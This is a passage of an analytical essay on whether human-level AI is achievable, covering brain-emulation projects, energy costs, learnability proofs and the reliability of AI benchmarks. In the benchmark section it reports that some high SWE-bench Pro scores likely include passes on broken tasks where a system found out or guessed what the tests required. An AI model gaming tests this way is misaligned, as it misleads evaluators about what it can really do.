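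A group called OpenWorm has been building a simulation of the worm since 2011. The group took the wiring from White's map, but researchers had recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers inferred many properties of its neurons from other species. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simulated worm can crawl in a basic way, but cannot yet learn or find its way by smell. Its simulated neurons send signals to its body but receive none back.

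BAAIWorm, by Zhao and colleagues (2024), closes that loop. It models 136 of the neurons at level 5, with many compartments and 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The team could check five of the neurons against electrical recordings. For the others, they assumed that neurons with similar functions have similar properties. They adjusted the connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms, so that resemblance is not an independent test of the model. The simulated worm then zigzagged towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. This movement is better evidence, but it covers only one behaviour.

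Progress has been slow partly because the wiring map omits some of the worm's signals. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the map, because neurons also release substances that affect cells they don't touch. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation includes neuropeptides, an important class of these substances.

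Evidence from worms also suggests that a copy need not get every connection right. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both crawl and feed normally. This supports Simon's distinction between copying a particular thing and making another of the same type.

Researchers can name much of what is missing from models of the worm and have only recently been able to measure it, so I don't think the record shows that even a tiny nervous system is too complex to model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. But the record also weakens the case for optimism, because Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle in 2008 to trying to emulate an invertebrate, and 18 years later nobody has finished one.

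### The fly

The fruit fly has far more neurons than the worm, but modellers have a better map of them. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons took 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model the same year. They gave more than 127,000 of its neurons the leaky integrate-and-fire rule from the earlier example. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and each neuron excited or inhibited its neighbours according to an earlier prediction of its chemical signal. The team adjusted only one number, which scales the effect of every synapse. They chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends the feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum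 rate.

They then simulated feeding and antenna grooming, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Some experiments recorded which neurons became active, while others silenced or activated neurons to see whether the behaviour changed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, whose report Shiu co-wrote, 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. The model also indicated that a group of taste neurons with a previously unclear role inhibits feeding.

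This is good evidence for scale separation in those two circuits, because a model with one adjustable number can hardly be tuned to fit the answers in advance. The model leaves out gap junctions and most of the slower chemical signals, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. If such details were essential to feeding and grooming, the model should have failed more often. But both circuits produce simple, almost reflex-like responses that researchers already knew well. The model had no body, so the comparison with behaviour depended on which neurons fired, and the results are not evidence about how flies learn, court or fight.

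Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) found further evidence that wiring carries much of the information. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, using measured connections, and adjusted the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect movement in film clips. Several types of simulated neuron then responded to movement as their real counterparts do, although the team had not trained them to match recordings of neural activity. When they removed the correct wiring or the distinction between excitation and inhibition, the results got much worse.

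A model can behave like an animal without copying its brain. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fly with 67 body segments and trained an artificial neural network to control it. The simulated fly walks and flies along the paths of real flies, even through rapid turns, but the researchers did not derive the network from a fly's brain.

### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The model had nearly ten million neurons, each modeled as many compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Fugaku reportedly needed about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

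The team had measurements of how different types of mouse neuron respond and of which regions connect to which, but they did not have the wiring between individual neurons. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which is roughly 0.2% of the brain's volume and contains about 120,000 neurons. So the team had to generate most individual connections from statistics. Their simulation had no body and did not learn, and they didn't test whether it could do anything a mouse does.

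The result shows that a supercomputer can run a level 5 model of this size, but it doesn't show that the model is right. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly describe simulations that approach the size of a human brain as tests of feasibility with simplified biology. They think mouse and human models will remain short of data for the foreseeable future, because nobody can record every neuron in brains that large. They propose studying small animals thoroughly enough to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, then applying that knowledge to larger brains.

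### Planets that don't solve equations

A brain runs on 20 watts, but that may not mean intelligence takes little power to compute, because the brain may not work by carrying out computations. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that insisting a brain goes through a series of operations when it perceives a textured surface is as absurd as saying that "the planets are necessarily solving differential equations" when they orbit the sun.

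Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, developed this into an argument about cost, which he describes as the version that formed in his head after reading Dreyfus:

1. Planets and soap films follow mathematical laws without calculating anything.
2. A brain might likewise produce intelligent behaviour without calculating it.
3. If so, the brain's existence doesn't tell us how much computing the same behaviour would take.
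4. A computer could simulate every atom in a brain, but this would be far too expensive.
5. So AGI on a digital computer might be possible in principle and still never be feasible.

This argument does not dispute step 4 of the computability argument but casts doubt on step 6. A month later, Topper (2023) rejected it in *Is the Human Brain a Computer?*, relying on the extended Church-Turing thesis. This thesis adds a claim about efficiency to the physical thesis. It holds that a digital computer can simulate any physical system using computing resources that grow at most as a polynomial of the system's size and running time. If that is true of brains, they cannot produce results that would take a computer exponentially longer.

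One can arrange the supports of a soap film so that finding the smallest possible surface is equivalent to a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose work Topper cites, explains that the film often settles into a shape that is smaller than any slight variation of it but not the smallest of all, so it does not reliably solve the problem. Planets are not faster than computers either, since the Earth takes a year to complete an orbit that a laptop can predict in a moment.

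Quantum computing is a likely exception to the extended thesis. A quantum computer could factor a large number in polynomial time, and no known method lets an ordinary computer do the same, though nobody has proved that none exists. According to Topper, certain quantum computations are the only physical systems Aaronson knows of that are exponentially harder to simulate. A brain would therefore be an exception only if it ran computations of that kind, and Tegmark's calculations suggest that its quantum states disappear much too quickly for that.

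Topper's reply is a strong argument against an exponential slowdown, but even a polynomial slowdown can require an enormous amount of computation. Simulating a brain molecule by molecule satisfies the extended thesis and still takes 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second. Topper cites existing estimates of the brain's computing power to show that the computation needed is feasible. But the low estimates assume that a model of neurons and synapses leaves out nothing essential, and the extended thesis doesn't support that assumption. Evidence for it has to come from work like Shiu's on the fly brain.

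### Brains that exploit their own material

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that the assumption is false. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions. Someone must be able to describe it in a way that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material, and the description must be rich enough to account for everything the system can do. A pocket calculator passes, because its makers could use different components and get the same sums. She argues that a brain fails:

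1. Nervous systems are expensive to run, so evolution favoured those that process information cheaply.
2. The cheapest way to process information is to use as many physical properties of the available material as possible.
3. Brains therefore use the detailed chemistry of living cells, not just electrical pulses.
4. A description that leaves out this chemistry will not capture all of a brain's abilities.
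5. A digital simulation that includes it would take far too much energy.

She illustrates the second premise with an arm used for signalling. The arm conveys one bit if only "up" and "down" count, and much more if every angle counts, but the code then depends on the properties of arms and is harder to transfer to another object.

Her example also suggests how a digital copy could keep up. As she notes, the number of useful angles depends on how many an observer can tell apart. If an observer can distinguish 64, then six arms that each move only up or down can convey the same information. That takes six times as many arms, which is wasteful but possible. Such waste is a burden for an animal, which has to find food to fuel its brain. But a data centre can draw 20 megawatts, a million times as much as a brain, so a digital copy could be a million times less efficient and still run.

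Whether the waste would stay below that limit depends on the level of detail. A Blackwell Ultra chip uses about 5.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation. Ignoring memory, cooling and idle time, the estimates above would then require the following power:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Power | Multiple of a brain's 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10<sup>15</sup> | 560 watts | 28 |
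| Level 4, spiking neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 560 kilowatts | 28,000 |
| Level 5, compartments | 10<sup>22</sup> | 5.6 gigawatts | 280 million |
| Level 6, small molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.6 terawatts | 280 billion |

The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. So if a copy has to include the chemistry of level 6, Chirimuuta is right that nobody could run one on present hardware. At level 4, a single data centre would have more than enough power.

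The mouse simulation suggests that real programs can be much less efficient than the table implies. Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts. If the simulation used the whole machine, simulating one second of cortical activity took about a billion joules, whereas ten million neurons in a living brain use roughly 0.002 joules in a second. Scaled up to 86 billion neurons and run at normal speed, the same simulation would need about 8 terawatts. Better hardware would reduce this figure considerably, because Fugaku is an older, general-purpose machine that performs far fewer operations per joule than an AI chip. The estimate still supports Chirimuuta's claim that scaling up detailed biological models takes enormous resources.

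The fourth step of her argument is harder to defend. Evolution favours efficiency, which explains why brains use chemistry, but a simple rule might still summarise what the chemistry does. She acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can omit, and cites a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which a very simplified model of mouse visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. The fly model also suggests that a model can omit much of the detail. Learning supports her argument better, because it depends on chemical changes that these models mostly leave out. She also says that researchers have not yet estimated how much computing a model of a circuit's chemical and electrical signals would take.

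Her conclusion applies to "human-like" AGI, by which she means a machine that achieves human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's processes. She allows that artificial neural networks may already process information in an "alien" way that people could choose to call intelligence.

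## Whether human-level AI needs a copy of the brain

A machine with what Chirimuuta calls "alien" intelligence would avoid most of the difficulties of copying a brain. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody could build one, because one of their premises is that human-level intelligence requires an emulation. Some people who think human-level AI is possible also argue from emulation, as Chalmers did in 2010, though he didn't claim it was the only route. If it is, then step 6 of the computability argument, that people can build human-level AI, won't hold until someone can copy a brain. Otherwise, people might build human-level AI while still knowing very little about how brains work.

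### Matching what a brain does

Rapaport describes an ability as a function f that gives an output for each input. A machine might compute the same f as a person by any method, or it might use the same algorithm and perhaps the same way of storing data. He calls matching the outputs "simulation", which is close to a functional match, and matching the method "emulation", with many cases in between.

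Sorting is a simple example. A librarian can put 1,000 books in order by taking one at a time and inserting it among the books already sorted, which takes about 250,000 comparisons on average. Or she can split the pile in half repeatedly, sort the small piles and merge them, which takes fewer than 10,000. Both methods produce the same shelf, so someone who only wants the books sorted doesn't need to know which one she used, and copying it could waste effort.

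Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith define AI as modelling mainly "the functions of the human brain". This leaves open whether something very unlike a brain could perform those functions. He thinks they treat the brain, the neurocognitive system and intelligence as the same thing, when one aim of AI research is to find out whether intelligence needs a brain.

He also notes that there is no generic brain, so an emulation would have to copy a particular person's. An AGI only has to perform within the human range, a point he credits to his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro. Two good doctors may disagree about a patient, and a machine could be as good as either without always agreeing with one of them.

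Rapaport argued in an earlier draft of *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) that intelligence need not be human. If dinosaurs had survived and humans had never evolved, the dinosaurs' descendants might have become intelligent with little or no language or tool use. That seems right, but it supports step 6 only a little, because an AGI has to match specifically human abilities, such as following a legal argument.

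Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. The comparison shows what is wrong with the premise that human-level AI requires emulating the brain, but it doesn't identify another method. The leading candidate is machine learning, from examples or from practice.

### A network that exists on paper

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors.

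In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that such networks are universal approximators. In the version that Landgrebe and Smith give, σ is any continuous function that isn't a polynomial. Take any continuous function f that turns n numbers into m numbers, any closed and bounded region K of possible inputs, and any error ε greater than zero. Then some network with a single layer of k units satisfies

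‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in K, where g(x) = C σ(Ax + b)

The numbers in A and b determine what each unit responds to, and those in C determine how the network combines the units' outputs.

Suppose that f(x) = x², that x lies between 0 and 1, and that σ(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit can then bend a straight line at one point. Ten units can produce ten straight pieces that meet the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, with an error of at most 0.0025. A hundred units reduce the largest error to 0.000025. But the theorem guarantees nothing outside the region. At x = 2, the ten-unit network gives 2.9 instead of 4.

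Supporters of neural networks infer that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem has three restrictions:

- It only states that suitable weights exist, not that training on a finite amount of data will find them.
- It applies to a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas the situations that arise in nature are open and keep shifting.
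- It assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which non-ergodicity calls into question.

The restriction about training is the most serious. We can work out the weights for x² from its formula, but we have no formula for what a person would do, only examples of what people have done. The theorem also puts no useful limit on the size of the network. A grid with ten steps for each of 100 inputs has 10<sup>100</sup> cells, far too many for a network to have a unit for each, so a practical network has to use patterns in the data.

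The other two restrictions matter less for a single brain, because its inputs over a lifetime are bounded even if the world isn't. People change, but the function can take a person's whole history as its input. If a woman trusts a stranger on Monday but not on Tuesday, because he lied to her in between, one unchanging function can give both responses. The main difficulty is that no two people have the same history, so a learning program has to generalise to histories that weren't in its training data. This makes the function hard to find, but Landgrebe and Smith accept that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck".

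### What evolution's success is worth

Natural selection, a search process that neither understands nor plans, produced human brains. Chalmers, among others, has argued that engineers should therefore be able to produce human-level intelligence too.

In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a problem with this argument, which treats evolution's success on Earth as evidence that intelligence is not extremely hard to find. Whether intelligence evolves on half of all Earth-like planets or on only one in 10<sup>20</sup>, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on a planet where it did evolve. We therefore can't infer how often it evolves from our own existence, at least in any simple way. If the odds are one in 10<sup>20</sup>, repeating what evolution did might mean running through 10<sup>20</sup> histories like the Earth's before intelligence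 evolved.

Shulman and Bostrom found evidence without this bias in animals that are not our ancestors. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses learn quickly and solve problems. People would have been here to ask the question even if octopuses had never become intelligent, so octopus intelligence is evidence that a simple nervous system can develop into a fairly intelligent one without extraordinary luck. It is not evidence about how nervous systems began, or about the later development from octopus-like abilities to language and science. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a weaker, probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument largely holds.

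The search may still have taken too much computation to repeat. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that simulating all the nervous systems involved, within a year, would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. Even the low figure would require about four million billion of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Engineers can search more efficiently than evolution, which wasn't directed at intelligence and selected largely for other traits, such as resistance to disease. But we can't tell from the history of life how much computation they can save.

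### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Evolution was a slow way to search, but *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that even the best possible learning method would be far too slow to find a human-level program from data. The paper's proof of intractability assumes that human cognition is a form of computation, so it does not dispute that such a program exists.

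They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is as follows:

- She can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of up to n binary digits, with something a human might do in it.
- She has to find a program A no longer than some limit K.
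- In new situations drawn from D, A has to choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would.

If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B<sub>s</sub> contains those a human might show in situation s, the last condition is

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n)

For example, if ten out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, chance is 1%, and A has to do slightly better than 1%. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its probability of success also shrinks no faster than this.

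The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It again supplies samples from a distribution, but each one now pairs a string of n digits with a single digit, 0 or 1, as the answer. One of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some efficient program of size at most k always gives the right answer, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than

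1/2<sup>n<sup>1−δ</sup></sup>

where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 10,000 and δ is 1/2, this advantage is about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>. The problem is to say which of the two is true.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, although it looks easy. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many for which decades of research have found none. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

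Van Rooij and colleagues then reason like this:

1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the answers 0 and 1 as behaviours.
3. Run M many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will very probably find one that is noticeably better than chance. If no program of that size can beat chance, M can't find one.
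5. So the best program's score reveals which case is true, and M has given a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance.
6. No fast solution exists, so M doesn't exist either.

They conclude that the time or data needed to learn human-like behaviour becomes astronomical as situations approach real-life complexity. In their view, any AI built in the next few decades will therefore be at best a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, and argue that building these separately wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and combine the parts would be a fast way to make the whole.

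### Human behaviour is not just any behaviour

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof changes the meaning of D partway through. D is at first the distribution of human behaviour, but when M receives the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could be very good at learning what people do and still be useless on those other distributions. So the proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program can do, which computer scientists already knew.

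Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show that something must have gone wrong in the argument. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would apply equally to telling bright images from dark ones, which is trivial.

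The proof's low standard of success makes the gap easy to see. Suppose that each situation is the beginning of an English text, and the behaviour is the next word, from a vocabulary of 50,000. If people might plausibly write any of 100 words at each point, a random guess succeeds 0.2% of the time. A program that always answers "the" does much better, because about one word in twenty of written English is "the". It meets the standard for texts of any length, so this kind of human behaviour can't be one of the hard cases. The program is clearly not human-like, but van Rooij and colleagues chose a low standard to make their result stronger, and real behaviour has enough pattern in it for a one-word program to meet that standard.

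Iris van Rooij has stressed that the distribution D in the proof isn't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it in polynomial time. Guerzhoy answers that this condition excludes far too little. It still allows, for example, distributions in which each answer comes from a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything like that.

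A better defence might be that people can behave in arbitrarily complicated ways. Van Rooij and colleagues write that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. If so, human behaviour includes the results of every program, even those that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this makes the proof work. People can hold very little in their heads, so they write down intermediate steps, and a program with access to those steps can learn the behaviour much more easily. People also tend to follow procedures that someone has already described, perhaps in computer code that the program could learn from. Someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key would remain unpredictable, but other people can't predict those messages either, and we don't consider people unintelligent for that.

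A general proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. No learner is better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem, but a bias can suit a particular kind of problem very well. The network that learned ImageNet checked every part of a picture for the same small patterns, which suits photographs because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture.

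Children show that a suitable bias for learning human behaviour exists. A child learns to behave like a human in under twenty years, from a limited number of examples, because she inherits a brain that is good at it. If learning human behaviour were intractable for every learner, however well prepared, she would fail too. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find that bias and engineers may never find an equivalent. Guerzhoy agrees that they may not. He argues only that nobody has proved machines can't learn human-level intelligence, and doesn't claim to have proved that they can.

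An AGI also doesn't have to behave exactly like a human. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Yet it would be bad at predicting the moves of an ordinary club player. Similarly, a machine that did everything as well as people do, but in its own way, could fail Ingenia's task and still be an AGI.

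### Why a high score may mean little

Whether training can find a program with human-level abilities is therefore a question of fact. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. Landgrebe and Smith argued in October 2026 that this evidence is much weaker than it looks.

Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. A program has to fix each problem, and the project's own tests check whether the fix works. On SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked, the best systems reported scores near 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced it would stop reporting those scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce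 some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests those solutions were in their training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

Contamination inflates a system's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. About 82 of the 500 problems in the set, or roughly 16%, are flawed. If the tests for all of them rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. So a score of 80% might come from an excellent system or from one that memorized solutions.

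Researchers had already released SWE-bench Pro in 2025, which they designed to be harder and less open to contamination. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They admit that harder tasks explain some of the difference, but their 23% figure is out of date. By OpenAI's account, the best score had since reached 80.3%, and OpenAI then judged that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If no system could pass a broken task fairly, the highest fair score would be about 70%. The 80.3% must therefore include some passes on broken tasks, either because their tests were too lenient or because the system found out or guessed what the tests required. The rise from 23% is too large to dismiss, but 80.3% is not a reliable measure of how much of such work a machine can do properly.

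Landgrebe and Smith found similar faults elsewhere. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting contamination works reliably in all cases. Language models that grade other models' answers tend to prefer longer answers and ones with citations, whether or not the answers are correct.

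On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Choosing the best of many results raises the score even if the versions are equally good. If chance typically moves a rating up or down by 10 points, the highest-rated of 20 equally good versions will be rated about 19 points too high on average.

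Landgrebe and Smith attribute these problems to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical patterns tended to break down once governments used them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, a school that teaches only to the exam can raise its marks without its pupils knowing more about the subject.

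The criticism is mostly fair, and Landgrebe and Smith don't exaggerate what follows from it. They write that a faulty benchmark doesn't show whether an ability is present or absent, and that it would be a mistake to treat these failures as support for their claim that AGI is impossible. They do expect, however, that machines will be unable to cope if evaluators keep supplying material that was not in the training data and that developers can't optimise for.

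### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the kind of test they have in mind. The test, which the ARC Prize Foundation described in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), puts a system into small game-like environments that it hasn't seen before. The system has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all the environments, but the best frontier AI system scored 0.50% when the test came out.

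That changed within six months. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each came from a different harness, the software that passes information between a model and its environment. The lower score is from the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. For the higher score, Astra used features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view.

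The lower score is the right one for measuring how much the models themselves have improved since March. The 99.9% is still relevant to what a machine can do. For a functional match, a machine can rely on software around the model, just as people use notebooks, provided that nobody has built the answers into that software.

These results count against the prediction that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training data, but they don't completely refute it. Although the environments were new to the systems, by September developers had known for months what sort of test it was and could have trained their models on similar games. Each environment also has fixed rules and a goal that somebody chose, unlike a conversation or a career, so Landgrebe and Smith could say that the test is still too tidy. But they can no longer use it as an example of machines failing at what people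 find easy, as they could have in March. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is an AGI.

### Longer tasks

Most human work involves tasks that take longer than a short puzzle, so the research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

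The measure has several limits. METR says that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the latest figure is only a lower bound. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. A model with a horizon of 16 hours also still fails at half of the tasks of that length, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in an employee, even one who finished the other tasks in minutes. The trend is too steep for these limits to explain it, but the figures describe METR's tasks, and real work often has no agreed test for whether it is finished.

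Research is a good example of such work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A check on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

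Two cases are very few, and the original authors may have been strict judges of work on their own questions. Both models are also older than Astra. Still, experts on the subject judged the work themselves rather than relying on an automatic score, so this is a useful supplement to the benchmarks. It suggests that carrying out a research plan and knowing what would make a result worth having are separate abilities, and that these systems were much better at the first.

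OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours.

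### Abilities without a copy

None of these systems is a copy of a brain. Their units resemble neurons only loosely, and their designers didn't take the connections from anyone's brain. Nobody has fully emulated even a worm with 302 neurons, but machines already write software, prove theorems and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. So many abilities that people once thought required human intelligence don't require emulation. Even if the benchmark scores are considerably inflated, anyone who claims that emulation is the only way to human-level AI now needs to explain why the remaining abilities should be different.

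A critic could call language models second-hand copies of the brain, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which brains produced. This is partly true, and it may explain why the models are better at tasks that people have written a lot about. But humans also get most of their knowledge from what other people have written, and learning this way doesn't require a model of anyone's neurons. AlphaZero learned without using any human games.

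Landgrebe and Smith offer another reason, based on what they call practical intelligence, the abilities that guide much of what people do without their being aware of it. Someone carrying a full tray through a crowded café constantly adjusts her grip and her path, but she could not write down how she does it. They argue that machines can never learn these abilities because nobody could provide the training data.

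They are right that no library contains this knowledge. But a machine can produce its own data by practising, as a child does when learning to ride a bicycle, and engineers already train robots to walk this way. The harder problem is that practice in the real world is slow, and a robot's mistakes can cause damage. Simulated practice is faster, but it prepares a robot only for what the simulation includes. Machines don't yet have anything like the manual skill of an ordinary cook or plumber. Recent successes in mathematics and programming are weak evidence about how soon they will, because in those fields a computer can easily check millions of attempts.
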